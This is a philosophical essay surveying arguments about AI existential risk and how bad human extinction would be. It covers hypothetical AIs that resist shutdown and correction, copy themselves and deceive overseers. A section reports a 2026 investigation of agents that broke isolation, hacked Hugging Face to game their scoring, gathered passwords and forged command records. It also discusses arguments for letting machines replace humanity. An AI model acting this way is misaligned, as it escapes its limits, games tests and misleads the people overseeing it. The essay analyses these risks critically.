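Suppose a health service gives an AI the goal of keeping the waiting list for surgery as short as possible. The managers want sick people to get treatment sooner, but the goal covers only the length of the list. The list also gets shorter if doctors stop referring patients, or if patients die before their turn. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat his food. The managers could forbid bad shortcuts, but they can't forbid the ones they don't think of.

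A more intelligent AI would know exactly what the managers had meant. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could know this without changing its goal, just as a tax adviser may know what the legislature intended and still look for loopholes.

If the managers switch the AI off, the list will grow again, so the AI has a reason to stop them, even though nobody told it to value its own survival. Controlling the hospital's budget or having more computers would also help it keep the list short. It has a reason to resist correction as well, because it would be less likely to achieve its present goal if the managers gave it a better one.

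None of this would matter much if the AI were no more capable than the managers, because they could unplug it. But a superintelligence might foresee the attempt, copy itself elsewhere and deceive them. It could be certain that the list would stay empty only if there were no people left to join it.

Writers draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises. Vold and Harris conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat, while some others think that such systems would almost certainly kill everyone. The second conclusion needs much stronger premises, and several of the objections below weaken it without affecting the first.

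### Would greater reason bring better morals?

The orthogonality thesis is easy to accept for a chess program but less obvious for a machine that can think about anything people can. A stronger chess program has the same goal as a weaker one, and neither can evaluate whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

Chalmers frames the question as a disagreement between Kant and Hume. Kant held that a more rational being better understands what is moral and is more motivated to do it. Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire, which reason does not supply. Chalmers points out that if Kant is right, an intelligence explosion might also bring an explosion of morality. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell expressed a similar hope in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to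 care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong.

The mathematician Olle Häggström shows how much this hope requires. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, breaks it into three claims:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them (a form of cognitivism).
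- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a form of internalism).

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims, and the hope fails if any of them is false. Without the third, the hospital AI could learn that letting patients die is wrong, much as an atheist learns what the Ten Commandments forbid, and not change its behavior.

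Even if all three claims are true, people may not be safe. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then rearrange all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. The Kantian view implies that the machine would be good, but people are safe only if morality also favors preserving them. Most people who find the Kantian view comforting probably assume that it does, and many moral theories support them, but this is a further premise that the three claims do not establish.

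Hume's side also has a weakness, because the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI defend the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it as if it made hostile AI likely. Bostrom argued, for example, that an artificial mind need not care about loyalty or reputation as members of a social species do. That is true, but most artificial minds might still care about them. Engineers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward helpful behavior, which could make humane goals much more common than they would be in minds picked at random from all possible minds. The thesis implies that safety is not guaranteed, but any estimate of the danger has to come from facts about how people build AI.

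### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument has a logical flaw. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each.

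In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence, so a superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much better. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow, so Müller and Cannon try to make the argument work with a single meaning.

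If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could question whether this was a good way to spend a life and decide to do something else. An intellect that exceeds ours in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. The program AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human and threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. Writers on AI risk instead imagine a chess computer that realizes it would win more often with more electricity or with no living opponents. Such a computer has to consider what outside the game is relevant to its goal. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also consider whether the goal is worth having. They list thoughts that an imagined super-Go program could have on the usual account, such as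 "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and thoughts it supposedly could not have, such as that some things are more important than winning. They see no principled line between the two.

They also consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They object that people who warn of existential risk have neither stated nor defended this assumption, and that it would make "risk" a matter of taste. The second is that an AI might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible but think it needs its own defense.

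Häggström denies that there are two kinds of intelligence to confuse. He takes all intelligence to be instrumental because he can find no aspect of it that does not serve some goal. He also distinguishes considering a claim from accepting it. A superintelligent Go program could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative value. But if "negative value" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false. Intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs, so greater intelligence would make the program less likely to accept the claim, just as it makes a person less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

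Häggström replies that reflection needs a standard. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It would judge the switch by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always keep its current goal. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the first AI rewrites its goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then agree to care about ecosystems, but only for the sake of paperclips.

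This answers much of the charge, but not all of it. When someone asked Häggström why the AI could not see that ecosystems are worthier than paperclips, he said that an AI which switched goals for that reason would never really have had the paperclip goal. He admits that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he wants to show. People revise their goals without consulting a higher goal that they could state. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we ultimately want. He may be right, but a messy training process might produce an AI that is confused in the same way. Such an AI might neither pursue one fixed goal, as a paperclip maximizer would, nor choose its goals by moral reasoning.

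Häggström mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that an AI that reflects on its goals might eventually settle on one of a limited number of them. There would be more possible goals than the single one the Moral Realism Tall Order predicts, but fewer than orthogonality allows. Alignment would then mean starting the AI close enough to a good goal.

Müller and Cannon successfully rebut the claim that the definition of intelligence proves orthogonality. But the weak conclusion, that superintelligence poses a risk, requires only that some very capable system could keep a harmful goal. To refute it, they would have to show that reflection reliably improves a system's goals before the system does irreversible damage. Human experience is not very reassuring, since clever people can reflect on their lives for decades and become better at justifying what they wanted anyway. Müller and Cannon also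 warn that instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they acknowledge that they may be mistaken about the argument.

### From a useful means to a dangerous one

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have basic "drives" towards goals such as self-improvement. He defined these, in a passage Vold and Harris quote, as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The qualification matters because an AI can have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to. In Russell's example, a robot has some reason to avoid being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. That reason may never be strong enough to make it do anything alarming if its goals also include obeying its owner, or if its goal is to bring only one cup by nine o'clock.

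Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the claim precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in many simple decision problems, most goals make it best to avoid shutdown and keep options open. For example, suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. If the machine's goal ranks all ten at random, the top-ranked outcome is one of the nine in 90% of cases, and a machine that always chooses the best way to its goal will then stay on.

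The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also starts from randomly selected desires but reaches a less worrying result. He finds that instrumental rationality favors choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and give it more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the tendencies he does find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. The tendency to preserve desires is still worrying, because it would make an AI hard for people to correct.

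In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the claim that rationality requires agents to protect their goals from change. They argue that instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means only to goals they currently have, so an agent that abandons a goal no longer has to pursue it. But even if they are right, the practical danger remains. An AI that compares the results of its options by its present goal, like Häggström's paperclip maximizer, would predict that changing the goal leads to fewer paperclips, and would avoid changing it. The objection therefore works better against a claim about all rational agents than against a claim about machines that people might build to get results.

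The assumption of random goals is a bigger problem for the formal results. In the ten-outcome example, engineers could train the machine until it ranks being switched off first whenever they ask for it, and the 90% figure would not apply to that machine. But a company that rewards an AI for finishing long tasks despite obstacles is training it to persist, and people who want to stop the AI can be one of those obstacles. Instrumental convergence explains why this danger would not require a malicious designer. People have to test a given system to find out how strong the tendency is.

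### The case that disaster is almost certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, are much more confident. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI's own statement, *The Problem* (2024), says that under those conditions "the expected outcome is human extinction".

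MIRI makes four claims about the danger: AI will not stop at human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. The previous section covered the first claim. MIRI also supports it with the example of Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best.

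The argument depends mainly on the third claim. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people would not be safe even if they avoided King Midas's mistake and worded their wish correctly, because engineers do not write an AI's goals into it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce that behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes. One result was a taste for sweet food, which was a good guide to nourishment at the time. People now satisfy that taste with artificial sweeteners that contain no nourishment. Similarly, an AI that learned to please its users might end up wanting something that merely went together with pleasing them in training.

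Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the machine would win, but they do not claim to know how. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which is easy even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. They think people would get only one attempt at giving a superintelligence the right goals, since one with the wrong goals would not let anyone try again.

The comparison with evolution is the best part of their case because it explains how a system could fail to acquire the goal its makers rewarded, but it does not show that the failure would be nearly total. Evolution had no overseer who could notice an unwanted taste and correct it, or tell our ancestors what they were being selected for. AI companies can do both to some extent, by testing their models and training them on explicit descriptions of good behavior. But tests mainly measure behavior, and a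 system with bad goals might behave well as long as it knows that people can still correct it.

Near-certainty is also hard to reach with a chain of claims. If each of MIRI's four claims is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is about 66%. That is appallingly high, but it leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one claim is false. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that there are many routes to the same disaster, so blocking one achieves little. This reply supports the last claim, because a superintelligence would need only one route to victory. It does much less to support the claim about wrong goals, on which all the routes depend.

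Even a superintelligence with goals that differ from ours might have some reason to spare us, and doing so could take very little of its resources. Bostrom imagined a compromise in which machines would turn nearly all of the reachable universe into matter optimized for pleasure, but leave the Milky Way to humans and animals. He estimated that the machines would still have a hundred billion galaxies to convert. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept such a bargain. Extinction would be almost certain only if the AI hardly cared about people at all, or regarded them as too dangerous to leave alone. Either is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on one of them being almost inevitable.

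One can accept the basic argument without being as confident as Yudkowsky. Häggström defends orthogonality, instrumental convergence and goal preservation, yet in 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at roughly one in ten. His estimate differs from Yudkowsky's mostly because they disagree about how likely people are to fail to align AI or to stop in time.

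### Could people stop it on the way?

Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues develop this into what they call the checkpoints argument. It holds that a superintelligence can threaten humanity only after people make a series of choices, and that they can choose differently at each one. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons of mass destruction, or switch it off if it became dangerous.

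An AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centers. In a 2023 essay, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued that a superintelligence would recognize this and preserve humanity, since we would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is still far away. In 2016, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

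Swoboda and colleagues object that most of these checkpoints come after the superintelligence already exists, when they are least likely to work. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate officials, and break into weapons systems. It could also store copies of itself in many places, or make itself so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

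This argument is convincing for the off switch, which is useless against an opponent that has prepared for it. It is less convincing for the physical economy, because even a very persuasive machine could not get a chip factory built overnight. Richards and his co-authors are probably right that a superintelligence would need people for some time. But that need would protect people only while it lasted, and even then the superintelligence could dominate them, as farmers dominate the cattle they depend on. If it kept people alive to maintain its power stations, humanity would not be extinct, but it would still have suffered an existential catastrophe in the wide sense.

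The remaining checkpoint, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising, comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. People must recognize that they are about to build something dangerous, and everyone able to build it must agree not to. Recognizing the danger is difficult because new abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning and developers understand little of how the models work inside. Agreement is difficult because companies compete, and one that stops may lose to one that does not. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading laboratory joined.

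Companies might not refuse again if they had better evidence of danger. But the refusal shows that Pinker's advice, "don't build one," is harder to follow than it sounds, because every company and government capable of building one would have to follow it. A later section covers whether they should agree to a ban, and on what terms.

It may also be hard to tell at the time when an AI has become able to gain a decisive advantage. Vold and Harris point out that superiority in a few important domains could be enough. A company might therefore pass the last safe checkpoint with a system that still made foolish mistakes and that nobody would have called a superintelligence.

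### What AI agents did in July 2026

Until recently, these arguments rested on thought experiments. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 offers some real evidence, though the AI agents involved were far from superintelligent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model, and roughly one in twenty was a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol.

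Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to get a passing score without solving them. They soon had correct answers, but they believed the automated scoring system would reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents pursued the score at the expense of what it was supposed to measure, even though their instructions clearly said which method they had to use and that any other would fail. This is closer to the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which a system understands what people want but training has given it a tendency to do something else, than to King Midas's badly worded wish.

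The agents' reasoning also bears on the dispute between Kant and Hume. METR reports that the agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and the agents' behavior at least resembles that. A Kantian can reply that the agents were not rational enough to count as a counterexample, or that a system can produce the word "unethical" without any insight into ethics. Both replies are fair, but they make Kant's view less reassuring, because the systems companies are building may go on acting like this for a long time before they become perfectly rational.

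The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. The agents collected passwords and gained control of other computers without being told to, because doing so was useful for something else, as the thesis predicts. But they did not put their own survival first. Some ended their runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to gather information for the others. One researcher suggested to METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain this. An agent that sacrifices itself does not fit Bostrom's list well, though a group whose members will do so may be harder to stop than a single agent that protects itself.

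The agents also used deception to fool the scoring system. They developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and at least 7% of the records that METR studied contained such fakes. All the fakes that METR found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Still, a false record misleads whoever reads it, and an agent that did want to deceive its overseers could use the same skill.

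The incident gives almost no support to the claim that AI would win a conflict with people. The agents were wrong about the most important fact. They assumed that OpenAI's scoring system checked how they got their answers, but it did not, so they could have submitted the answers they had at the start. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, after most of the leading agents had stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine.

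The checkpoints worked less well. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage that led OpenAI to open a security investigation. The company paused some tests, installed a fresh copy of the affected software, which erased the messages agents had left there, and restarted its experiments on July 7. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. People had noticed a problem and intervened, as Schmidt had expected. They could still stop the machines, but they had not understood the problem and misjudged whether it was safe to continue.

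METR's investigation does not show that these agents would have harmed people if they had been more capable. It did not cover whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances, whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, or how it arose in training. How it arose matters most for the argument about superintelligence. If the behavior came from a particular mistake, engineers may be able to correct it in the next model, but if it came from rewarding success on difficult tasks, it could get worse as companies train models to succeed at harder ones.

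## How bad human extinction would be

If a superintelligence killed everyone, more than eight billion people would die. But nearly all of them will die within about a century anyway, many of them horribly and too young. Mogensen makes this point in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* to ask what extinction would add to the harm of those deaths. The main difference seems to be that when people die in the ordinary way, others live on. Philosophers disagree about why and how much this matters, and therefore about whether extinction by AI would be the largest massacre ever or something far worse than any massacre.

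### Going extinct and being extinct

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or ends their lives early against their will. Torres sorts philosophers by what they think about the state that follows.

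On an equivalence view, being extinct doesn't matter in itself, and extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children, the end of humanity would not be bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson concluded that people have no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction had no unwanted effects on present people, none of them would have grounds to reject a principle that allowed it.

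On a further-loss view, being extinct is bad as well, because of everything that humanity would miss. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". His concern was lost happiness, but humanity's extinction could mean other losses too. Hans Jonas thought that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, so morality would vanish with them. Günther Anders wrote that everyone who had ever lived would die a second death, since nobody would remember them.

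Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Some, following Arthur Schopenhauer, believe that life is bad by its nature. Others point to how much people suffer or how much they harm other species. Most oppose killing anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement only asks people to stop having children, though the Gaia Liberation Front has advocated using designer pathogens.

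Apart from a few extremists, all three camps would therefore condemn a misaligned superintelligence that killed everybody. An equivalence theorist would condemn it for eight billion murders and for the despair of people who knew that nobody would come after them. Torres, who holds this view with some qualifications and doubts that AI will cause extinction, thinks the view gives us very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe. A further-loss theorist would agree about the murders but might consider them the smaller part of the disaster. A pro-extinctionist would be horrified by the killing but would consider the resulting world without people an improvement.

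That last verdict is doubtful even on pro-extinctionist terms. A superintelligence that took apart the Earth for raw materials would destroy the forests too, so the environmental argument gives no reason to welcome it. Torres supports the argument from suffering with a long list of statistics, including the roughly 712 million people in extreme poverty. These show an appalling amount of misery, but not that most lives are worse than not existing or that later generations could not reduce the misery.

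### Peace, 99% and 100%

The best-known argument for a further loss compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) held that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill another 80 million. If we count only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as bad as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thinks the second difference is greater because the 80 million survivors could rebuild. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began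 only a few thousand years ago, so extinction could prevent nearly all of civilization's possible history.

His answer assumes that the survivors would recover, that their descendants would not destroy themselves soon afterwards, and that the future would be good on the whole. It also assumes that goods still count even if no one alive today will enjoy them. It doesn't depend on humanity lasting the full billion years, because a population of eight billion with lifespans of 80 years would add a trillion lives in ten thousand years.

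Parfit thought that both utilitarians and people with very different values would accept his ranking. Utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. The others care little about the sum of happiness and much more about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (science, art and progress towards a just world). They would mourn the loss of the highest achievements in these areas, which probably lie in the future.

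After a nuclear war, the survivors would be poor and sick, but they could decide what to do next. If a superintelligence killed 99% of people and remained in control, the other 80 million could rebuild only if it let them. On a further-loss view, which gives more weight to whether people can ever recover than to how many die, losing a conflict with AI could therefore be much worse than a pandemic with the same death toll.

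### Bostrom's numbers

Parfit's figure of a billion years is for people who stay on Earth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered how many people there could be if they settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Each computer could then simulate 10²⁵ minds at once, for a total of 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each mind lived for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

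Some people doubt that a simulation could be a person, so Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Despite these figures, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because delay loses only the beginning of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion equally valuable years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million of them. He therefore advised utilitarians to "minimize existential risk". Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss that extinction would cause, but according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom's phrase referred to the loss caused by delay. He returned to the timing of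 superintelligence in a 2026 paper, covered later.

It hardly matters whether 10³⁸ or 10²³ is closer to the truth. Other assumptions matter more, including that a good life counts for just as much when there are already many others, and just as much if it happens later. Bostrom says his conclusion survives some discounting of the future, but a constant discount rate quickly becomes severe. At 1% a year, a life ten thousand years from now has less than 10⁻⁴³ the weight of a life today, so 10³⁸ such lives would count for less than one person now. Most utilitarians reject such discounting, with good reason, since it is hard to see why someone's pain should matter less because it happens later.

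Bostrom also assumes that these lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because a civilization able to settle the stars could surely provide decent conditions. Even if it could, it might not. The world is richer than ever, but it still contains the 712 million people on Torres's list. If the future contained more suffering than happiness, a larger future would be worse.

### Worse for whom?

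A person-affecting view counts only losses to people who exist or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, Bostrom's 10³⁸ people will never exist, so their absence is not a loss to anyone. Bostrom estimated that extinction would still take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he considered roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important, but it would not automatically take priority over everything else.

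He added that if present people have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy a future in space, they personally have an enormous amount to lose from extinction. They could also lose it through delay, because they might die of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to balance safety against speed.

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, uses an imaginary case to test the view that nothing can be bad unless it is worse for someone. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. The view implies that this outcome is not bad. Parfit thinks that conclusion is deeply mistaken, though he admits that it is not obviously so.

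His reply starts from cases in which our choices affect who will exist. Clare can conceive a child now who will have a disease and die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Energy policy has the same effect on a larger scale. A cheap, polluting policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries the people who die in the floods and heat waves it causes owe their existence to it. The policy isn't worse for any of them, yet it seems plainly wrong. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem.

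Clare's case is a powerful argument against the strict principle, but it doesn't show that extinction is bad. Clare is choosing between two possible children, whereas extinction means there are no children at all. Someone could consistently believe that future people should be as well off as possible and still see nothing good in there being more of them.

Parfit therefore argues that being brought into existence can benefit people, just as it can harm them. If Sam's life would be fifty years of suffering, having it would be bad for him, even though never existing would not have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam. If existence can also benefit people in this way, extinction would be worse than survival because it would be less good for people. Parfit still regards this principle as person-affecting, in a wide sense, but it counts possible lives and so has the same implications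 here as an impersonal view.

Narveson rejected the symmetry, holding that it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create happy people. Parfit objects that nobody says the same about misery, since creating miserable people is as bad as making existing people miserable. A defender of Narveson can reply that a miserable child has a complaint, while a child who was never conceived has none. Parfit answers that a happy child would have reason to be grateful, and that complaints outweigh gratitude only to some degree. This weakens Narveson's position but does not refute it, because some people will still think nobody is owed the chance to become grateful.

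If every possible life counts and more good lives are always better, then an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In 1984 he rejected wide principles because they seemed to imply it, but he later thought one of them could help avoid it.

We can also regard extinction as a special loss without adding up lives. Mogensen mentions philosophers who think that humanity is itself valuable and that we should conserve it. This view fits how most people feel about the end of the species better than Bostrom's arithmetic does. On this view, extinction is much worse than the deaths alone, but there is no reason to think it is 10³⁸ times worse than anything else.

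### Three cases

The views diverge most clearly when the outcome is not a massacre.

| View | Painless extinction | Extinction with suffering | Survival under permanent domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad if it cuts lives short; not bad if people freely stop having children | As bad as the deaths and suffering | As bad as it is for the people who live through it |
| Further-loss | Very bad either way | Worse still, but often mainly because of the lost future | Depends on how much of value is lost |
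| Pro-extinctionist | Good if voluntary | Terrible at the time, better afterwards | Usually bad, because human suffering goes on |

A superintelligence that killed everyone in their sleep would cause no suffering, but it would still take decades of life from most people, so an equivalence theorist would condemn it. If it instead persuaded everyone to stop having children, an equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong, provided that the choice was free. That condition is hard to meet, because people might be unable to tell a superintelligence's advice from manipulation.

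Everyone agrees that extinction involving great suffering would be terrible, but people would still make different trade-offs. Suppose we could prevent either the extinction of eight billion people or two disasters in different centuries that would each kill five billion. Someone who counts only deaths should prevent the two disasters, because they would kill more people. A further-loss theorist, who thinks extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths it causes, would prevent extinction, because humanity could recover from the two disasters.

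Domination is the hardest case. During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red than dead". McMahan (1986) thought the comparison should include future generations, for whom nuclear war would be a greater evil than Soviet domination. But unlike the Soviet Union, an AI regime might never collapse. Bostrom has suggested that a single world power would have no outside competitor and could perhaps use surveillance to make itself immune to revolt.

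If people lived comfortably under such a regime, a strict person-affecting view would give surprisingly little reason to object to it. Most of those born later would not have existed without it, so it would not be worse for them as long as their lives were worth living. A total utilitarian, by contrast, might have to call this outcome almost as bad as extinction. Ten billion people on Earth, each living for a century, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, which is only a millionth of what Bostrom's cautious estimate allows for a single century in the supercluster. But it is hard to believe that 10¹⁷ good lives make almost no difference.

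Someone who values self-government or a just society can explain the loss better. People under AI rule might still write novels and raise children, but they would never decide together how to live. That is also a reason to count permanent domination as an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom and Toby Ord do. Their classification would be hard to justify on a pure equivalence view. If the regime made people's lives worse than not existing, it would be worse than a painless extinction on nearly every view.

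### Could AI carry on what matters?

If the worst thing about extinction is the lost future, machines might preserve that future. Bostrom's definition of existential risk arguably allows for this, as noted earlier, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. In a Salon article (2023), Torres uses "terminal extinction" to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and "final extinction" to mean that it also leaves no successors. People who want to prevent "human extinction" may therefore be trying to prevent different outcomes.

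According to the commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defended the replacement of humans by machines decades ago. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the idea has recently gained support, though some of its advocates explicitly oppose harming anyone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died out.

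Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that the "good and decent thing" would be to let humanity dwindle and leave the world to artificial beings. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and without human vices such as cruelty. Because land, energy and materials are limited, he wants them to go to these beings, who could use them to live much better lives than ours. He holds that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if this takes comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. He rules out force and suicide, and he expects the last humans to have their artificial descendants for company.

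This argument does not support a superintelligence killing people. But *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a hypothetical powerful utilitarian AI that reaches much the same conclusion, that humans use too much space and energy, and acts on it without asking. The paper calls it "folly" to rely on AI's moral insight to protect people.

The forum essay *Why I Am Not a Successionist* rejects replacement for a more personal reason. Its author would never sterilize or kill family members to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and feels a similar loyalty to humanity. Shiller finds this attachment understandable but thinks nothing weighty justifies it. The family example is a good reply to him, because few people think loving parents need to prove their children are better than the alternatives. But loyalty to a species may not deserve the same respect, since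 appeals to "one's own kind" have also excused much cruelty.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?* raises the more basic problem that the successors might not be conscious. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they wrote great books or played brilliant chess. A civilization of unconscious machines could similarly advance every science while nobody experienced any of it. According to the commentary, a rogue AI would probably not be a worthy successor either. If people built it as a tool to cure cancer, and it gave everyone cancer to speed up the research, there would be little reason to expect it to have the qualities they would want in a successor.

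The commentary responds to Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who propose artificial successors only as insurance in case a disaster such as a pandemic wipes people out. Their proposal is more modest than Shiller's, but it offers little protection against AI itself. A rogue superintelligence could stop the successors from taking over, and a friendly AI strong enough to prevent that could probably have saved people too.

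The qualities the successors would need depend on what made extinction bad. For a utilitarian, they would have to be conscious and have good lives. For someone who values science, art and justice, they would have to care about these things, not just produce papers and pictures. Someone who wants to conserve humanity itself might accept only descendants who had changed very gradually. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* takes this view. An equivalence theorist would not need successors, but would insist that nobody was killed or forced to make way for them. A misaligned superintelligence that exterminated humanity would fail the equivalence theorist's condition and could meet the others only by luck.

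Even if people could build successors that met all these conditions, it would not follow that humanity should disappear. Shiller's argument relies on a shortage of resources, but Bostrom's successors would have 10¹³ stars. Leaving one to humans would take almost none of their resources, and conscious beings would still exist if the machines turned out not to be conscious.

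## How much weight an uncertain extinction risk deserves

A terrible disaster may deserve little attention if it is unlikely enough. Governments do not prepare for an alien invasion, although one could cause human extinction. Many writers think AI is different, because the loss would be so great that even a small probability of it matters. Müller gives a cautious version of this argument in his 2020 article. He thinks the risk is worth discussing even if its probability is very low, because people who find the case against a singularity convincing may still be wrong.

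This conclusion is modest, since discussion takes little time or money. It is harder to say whether a government should spend billions to reduce the risk or give up a useful technology because of it. Most people who try to answer that start from expected value.

### The expected-value argument

To find the expected value of an action, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this standard it beats saving 90 people for certain.

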